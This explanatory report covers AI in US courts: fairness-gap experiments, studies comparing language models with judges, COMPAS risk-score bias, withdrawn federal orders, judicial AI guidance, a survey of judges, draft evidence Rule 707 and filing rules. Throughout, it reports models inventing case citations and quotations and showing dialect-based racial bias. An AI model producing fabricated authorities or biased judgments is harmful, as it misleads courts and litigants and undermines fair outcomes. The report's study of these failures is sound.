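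Models do much better when they are given the text of the opinion. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models the full text of New York appeals decisions and asked whether each of 3,396 claims about them was supported, contradicted or not addressed. The best models were right up to 97% of the time. They were worse at identifying claims that an opinion did not address than claims it contradicted, and their performance dropped most on claims with a plausible but fabricated citation.

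Two models can also check each other. In his October test, Demir paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with a "decision model", which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, and accepted an answer only when both agreed. Wrong holdings fell from 18.4% of all items to 9.4%, but the share of items unnecessarily sent to a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

### The human-AI fairness gap

Roberts's phrase "human-AI fairness gap" also appears in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022). In two experiments, they asked laypeople to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. With everything else equal, participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer.

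The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the person a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. In some circumstances participants saw the robot court as no less fair than the human one. They seemed to prefer human judges more because they expected an accurate and thorough decision than because they expected the judge to listen to or understand the litigant. If so, better machines could narrow the gap, and Roberts was prudent to write "at least at present". The finding fits less well with his larger argument that human judges matter because they can read another person.

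A follow-up, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), tested the arrangement that courts are more likely to adopt, in which a human consults the machine but makes the final decision. Across two experiments, 7,651 people rated how fair it was for a person alone, an algorithm alone, or a person advised by an algorithm to set bail, pass sentence or settle an arbitration. Participants again saw the algorithm alone as less fair, but adding a human reviewer eliminated the gap, even when the reviewer barely scrutinized the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partially among some others.

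This result is a reason to doubt that public trust shows human review works. A judge who approves every software recommendation can make the process look fair again without changing any outcomes. At Rice, Roberts said judges would need courage to disagree with AI, but the experiment suggests that the public may not penalize judges who lack it.

Other evidence is less favorable to the mixed arrangement. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025) reports a survey and two experiments on how people regard court rulings and statutes that AI helped to write. The more AI contributed, the less moral authority participants gave the result. Both findings can hold because Avery measured respect for the resulting law, while Chen and colleagues measured the fairness of the process. A defendant might accept that a judge who used AI had treated him fairly and still feel less bound by the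 ruling.

The participants in the fairness experiments evaluated other people's cases. Someone who has just lost custody of a child or gone to prison may care about different things. The ratings also reflect what people believed about AI when they took part, and those beliefs may change as more people use it.

### The same case before judges and models

Posner and Saran (2025) examined how well a machine would judge. In *Judge AI*, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier put to 31 US federal judges. The appeal was based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

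Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model act more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

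Posner considers the resemblance to students a flaw in the machine. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* On this view, judges learn from experience when a rule would produce an unjust result, and students don't yet have that experience. But experience could also make judges more confident in their sympathies without making them wiser. An unsympathetic defendant has a fair complaint if a likable one would have won on the same law and acts.

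The experiment cannot settle this dispute, because nobody has an independent measure of the right outcome. Posner and Saran acknowledge this in their introduction, writing that the answer may depend less on AI's progress than on old questions in legal philosophy. But in a summary that Claude drafted and they lightly edited for a Columbia Law School blog, they conclude that the study validates Roberts's skepticism. That conclusion is too strong for a study of one case and 31 judges, about eight for each version of the file.

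Other models showed the same rigidity in later experiments. In one that Posner described in his lecture, judges and models had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law, while the models applied the rules without error. When a rule determines the answer, it is hard to see the judges' inconsistency as good judgment.

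Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, while the humans weighed both. The models could therefore respond to a sympathetic case, though Posner and Saran's result might suggest otherwise, but whoever wrote the instruction had in effect chosen between law and justice in advance. This finding supports Roberts's point about gray areas better than the war crimes case does, though certain prompts made the models somewhat less rigid and newer models may differ.

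Katz and Zamir also found that the models varied much less than people did. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a similar result for sentencing, the task that Roberts thought most needed a human. Every model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did, and the paper goes further by suggesting that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately. But individual judges scatter around their own average by definition, and a machine that always gave the average would score perfectly even if the judges were all too harsh on some kind of defendant.

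Models can be consistent but biased in other settings too. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that models acting as jurors in sexual assault cases varied less than human jurors and were slower to convict, but showed similar psychological biases. A model's bias could affect more cases than a single judge's, because many courts could use the same model.

None of these experiments tests what Roberts wrote about a shaking hand or a break in eye contact, because the judges and the models worked only from written material. An experiment could test it by having judges watch defendants speak and say who was sincere, then comparing their answers with what the defendants did afterward.

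### Whether a person is owed a human judge

Even if a model matched the best judges in every case and the public rated it as perfectly fair, a defendant might still object that a person should decide whether to imprison him. More experiments of this kind would not answer that objection, because it concerns what the state owes him, which does not depend on whether most people are satisfied with machine judges.

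Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it could accurately predict what a good human judge would decide. The AI would base its predictions on correlations between things such as word patterns in legal texts, but a judge is supposed to decide for legal reasons. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes a related case against using language models to interpret legal texts. It calls the practice "Potemkin interpretation", a facade with nothing behind it, because words need more than the appearance of a judgment to have legal authority.

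A natural reply is that a litigant who receives the correct result, with sound written reasons, has lost nothing. In his lecture, Posner objected that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what produced its decision, but he also said that judges' published reasons often differ from how they really decide. This weakens his objection, because if hidden motives disqualify a machine, they should trouble us about judges too.

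A better reason to prefer a human judge is that a person can be held to account. A judge signs the decision, and the losing side can criticize that person's reasoning and character as well as appeal. Posner seemed to have this in mind when he said that if the arguments in a case are evenly balanced, he wanted a human to "flip the coin", so that people could argue about the result. The argument requires judges to make the decision themselves rather than approve a recommendation without examining it, but they need not be more accurate than machines or better at reading faces.

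## AI in use by courts: risk scores, judges' drafts and guidance

### Risk scores and bias

Courts in many US states consult risk-assessment tools when they set bail or sentence defendants, a practice that began long before ChatGPT. Roberts had these tools in mind when he mentioned concerns about due process, reliability and bias. The best known is COMPAS, from a company formerly called Northpointe. It scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using the defendant's criminal record and answers to a long questionnaire, but not race.

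In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years. COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not. It also gave low scores more often to white defendants who went on to reoffend (47.7%) than to black defendants who did (28.0%).

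Northpointe replied that ProPublica had measured the wrong thing. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how likely that defendant is to reoffend, and roughly six in ten of the people COMPAS flagged went on to reoffend, whether they were black or white.

Both sides could be right. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second will reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 70% of those who will reoffend, and 70% of the people it flags do reoffend.

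| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders it flags | 150 | 90 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 30% | about 13% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, which meets Northpointe's standard. But someone who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, which was ProPublica's complaint.

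*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gave the general relation. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *R* the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and *P* the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags is then *R* × (1 − *P*)/*P* × *p*/(1 − *p*). If *R* and *P* are the same for both groups and the tool wrongly flags anyone, the wrongly flagged share must differ whenever *p* differs. Designers can then equalize that share only by letting *R* or *P* differ between the groups. If the tool in the example still caught 70% of reoffenders but wrongly flagged 30% of non-reoffenders in both groups, it would flag 210 reoffenders and 210 non-reoffenders in the second group. Half of the people flagged in that group would reoffend, compared with 70% in the first group.

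A better formula therefore cannot remove the conflict, and someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. The arithmetic also assumes that the reoffending figures are correct, but they come from police and court records. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a tool can predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about who commits crimes.

The due process question reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a formula that Northpointe kept as a trade secret, and that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers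 and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings to judges, including that the formula is secret and that some studies had raised questions about bias against minority defendants.

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, but it declined in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. The warnings are also a weak protection, because a judge who learns that a score may overstate some defendants' risk still does not know by how much, or whether this defendant is one of them.

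More recent evidence raises doubts about how much the scores help. In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received recommendations from a simpler tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in only some cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. They also estimated that replacing the judge with the tool, or with a language model, would have made the decisions worse. This supports Roberts's preference for human judges, though the trial covered only one county.

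Language models add another risk because they respond to how people write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models statements by hypothetical defendants in either African American English or standard American English. The models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death for murder. Those models are now old and the task was artificial. Still, any court that used a model to assess a litigant's own words would have to test for this effect, and removing race from the input would not prevent it.

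### Two faulty federal orders

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix. A defense lawyer wrote to him that the opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law. He replaced the order and at first blamed the mistakes on clerical error.

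Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October. FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails* reports that both judges admitted, in replies made public later that month, that staff had used generative AI. Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. In Wingate's chambers, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges wrote that the drafts had gone onto the public docket before the usual review. Neals then put his policy in writing, and Wingate began requiring a second clerk to check each draft.

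These orders are relevant to Butterick's prediction that an invented citation would reach a published decision within three years. He feared that later readers would trust the source because a court had cited it, and that an invented holding would become a real one. Butterick later added to the commentary a case in which this nearly happened. The writer of one court order had found a brief's authorities persuasive, looked them up and discovered that they did not exist.

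The prediction came true in substance about a year and a half before its deadline. The clearest example is the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, in which a trial judge signed an order, drafted by a lawyer, that relied on two cases that do not exist. The state's Court of Appeals threw out the order in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected AI but did not establish who or what had invented the cases. A strict reader could also object that trial court orders seldom appear in the official law reports. The main errors lawyers found in Neals's opinion were false quotations and misstated outcomes from real cases, but a later reader could have relied on these as easily as on invented cases.

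Butterick's greater fear was that invented law would spread from one decision to another. That did not happen in these cases, because the losing side or a higher court caught the errors. But each case had lawyers with a reason to read the ruling closely, and a false citation in an order that nobody contests could go unnoticed much longer.

### The task force and its guidance

The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025), the federal courts' administrative agency, sent Grassley its own letter with the judges' replies. Its director, Judge Robert Conrad, wrote that he had set up an AI task force earlier that year and that interim guidance went to all federal courts on 31 July 2025. That was about a week after the two judges withdrew their rulings.

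The task force wanted to allow experiments with AI but cautioned against handing over "core judicial functions", including deciding cases. It recommended extreme caution with novel legal questions, where Roberts had argued that existing information runs out. It also recommended that users independently verify everything AI produces, and reminded judges that they are responsible for work done with AI's help. It said judges should consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and courts should consider listing the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

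Conrad described the guidance as a set of suggestions that forbids nothing outright. The judiciary declined to give FedScoop a copy, so a litigant who suspects that a judge relied on AI cannot check the judge's conduct against the full text. Conrad also acknowledged that his office does not systematically track official action over AI in court filings. It collects figures on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases, where a statute requires it. That leaves the national count of false citations to private collectors such as Charlotin.

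By September 2026 the task force had 24 members, had identified more than 60 issues and had made 30 recommendations, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Its chair, the appeals judge Sidney Thomas, thought more guidance might follow within a year. He also described how courts already use AI. People without lawyers brought 49% of appeals in his own Ninth Circuit the previous year, often in handwriting, and the court uses AI to turn their papers into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use it to check tens of thousands of filings against formal requirements, a job Butterick had proposed for it. These uses are much safer than legal research because a clerk can check for mistakes by comparing the software's output with the original page.

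### What federal judges report

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). In December 2025 they emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges, keeping the proportions of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. They received 112 replies (22.3%). The response rate ranged from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeals judges, only six of whom replied.

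Of the judges who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common was Westlaw's AI research tool (38.4%), ahead of ChatGPT (28.6%). Asked separately what they used AI for, 51% answered that they did not use it in their work. Fifteen of those judges had already reported using one of the tools, mostly rarely or monthly. Some may not count an AI feature inside a familiar database as AI, so even honest answers can understate use.

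Of the 110 judges who answered the question about how they used AI, 30.0% used it for legal research, the most common purpose, and 15.5% for reviewing documents, the second most common. Few used it for the work that Roberts wanted to keep human. Five used it to inform decisions, two to make them, and two to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. These figures depend on what judges know and will admit, and several did not know whether their clerks used AI. One judge reported that a clerk had tested a tool by asking it for a legal memo, and 10 of the 11 cases cited in the memo were fake.

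Chambers had no common policy on AI. A third of the judges let their staff use it, and some of them encouraged it, while 20.4% formally prohibited it and 17.6% discouraged it. Another 24.1% had no official policy, about four months after the task force issued its guidance. These categories overlap, because one judge who chose "formally prohibited" lets clerks do research with Westlaw's AI. Court administration had not offered training to 45.5% of the judges, and 15.7% were unsure whether it had. About three-quarters of those who were offered training took it.

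How far the results apply to other judges is uncertain. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of 9 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error, and most of the judges they sampled never answered. Sixty-nine respondents had used a listed tool. The share for the whole sample could therefore range from about 14%, if none of the 390 judges who did not answer had used one, to about 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone are not enough to rule them out. The survey also went out weeks after Neals and Wingate's admissions became public, when users had good reason not to disclose their use.

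The survey's most reliable findings are those that a few honest answers can establish. Some federal judges use AI in deciding cases, some forbid their staff to use it, and many were unaware of any training offered. The survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show whether use is rising.

The judges' comments also support Butterick's worry about filings from outside the court. One judge, who has 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, did not expect to catch invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless the opposing side pointed them out. Another described people without lawyers filing long, polished pleadings that are often frivolous, which multiplies the work for judges and their staff.

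### AI output as evidence

Roberts left AI in litigation to committees of the Judicial Conference, and the committee on evidence rules has gone furthest. Judge Jesse Furman, who decided the Cohen matter, chairs it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert witness's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. An expert who relies on AI has to meet that standard, but the standard does not clearly apply when someone offers AI output without an expert. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School writes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*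 (2026).

The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the draft, "machine-generated" evidence would have to meet Rule 702's standard if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The committee published the draft in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that criminal courts already face one. Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should always have to call an expert.

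In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but did not advance it. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee above this one also took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bellin's statement that the proposal "did not survive" public comment is too strong, because the drafting committee kept it for further study. The drafting committee also scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that the rule is more than three years from taking effect, even if the committee goes ahead.

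Utah's legislature passed its own Rule 707, although the state courts' rules committee had held off on AI rules until the federal amendments were complete, according to Utah Courts' *URE Meeting Minutes* (2026). Bellin instead proposes treating AI statements as hearsay. Courts generally exclude secondhand statements but have long-established exceptions for reliable ones. Furman's committee had doubted that hearsay law would fit, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

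In its notes to the revised draft, the committee suggests that judges ask whether a system's training data represent the population in the case, and whether the opposing party has learned enough about how the system works. Both questions are relevant to a case like Loomis's, but the federal evidence rules mostly do not apply at sentencing or bail hearings, so Rule 707 would not cover risk scores like his.

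The committee is also holding back a draft rule on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. A party who alleges a deepfake would first have to present some evidence of fabrication. The side offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely genuine than not, a higher standard than usual. The committee is waiting because courts have seen few such disputes. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The survey didn't count fakes that nobody noticed.

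### Rules for AI-assisted filings

There is no national rule, so a filer's duties depend on the court and sometimes on the judge. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) describes several approaches. Some judges require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, and a few want to know which tool they used and how. Others only remind lawyers of their duties under Rule 11 or warn them against entering confidential information into AI tools. One Texas county court requires a licensed Texas lawyer to check AI output against a traditional legal source. Legal databases have long used AI to rank search results, so when an order doesn't define "AI", a lawyer may not know that an ordinary search counts.

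The federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, does not plan to issue orders on AI and will rely on sanctions, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The Fifth Circuit reached a similar position. In November 2023 it proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used AI or that a human had checked its output. Many lawyers objected that they were already responsible for accuracy, and the court dropped the proposal in June 2024.

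From the start of 2027, the Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, will require lawyers and people without lawyers to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation, as Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. If they violate the rule, the court can disregard the affected issue, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose costs. Connecticut's state judges have adopted a similar duty to verify, and violators also risk losing their case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

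The Fifth Circuit's critics were right that a certificate adds little to a lawyer's duties. LoDuca signed the Mata filing under penalty of perjury without looking up a single case. A certificate may do more for self-represented litigants, who may never have heard of Rule 11 and would read the requirement on the form. The Tenth Circuit's power to disregard a single issue also lets judges penalize these litigants more than a warning would, without making them lose the whole case. But a certificate doesn't help someone check a citation if they lack access to a complete legal database.

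Henderson also reports that Charlotin has seen fewer cases of invented citations worldwide this year, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. But in Charlotin's own database, decisions from 2026 appear to outnumber those from all earlier years combined. The two are hard to reconcile unless he means that cases have fallen from a peak earlier this year. If the decline is real, it began before the Tenth Circuit's rule could have had any effect.
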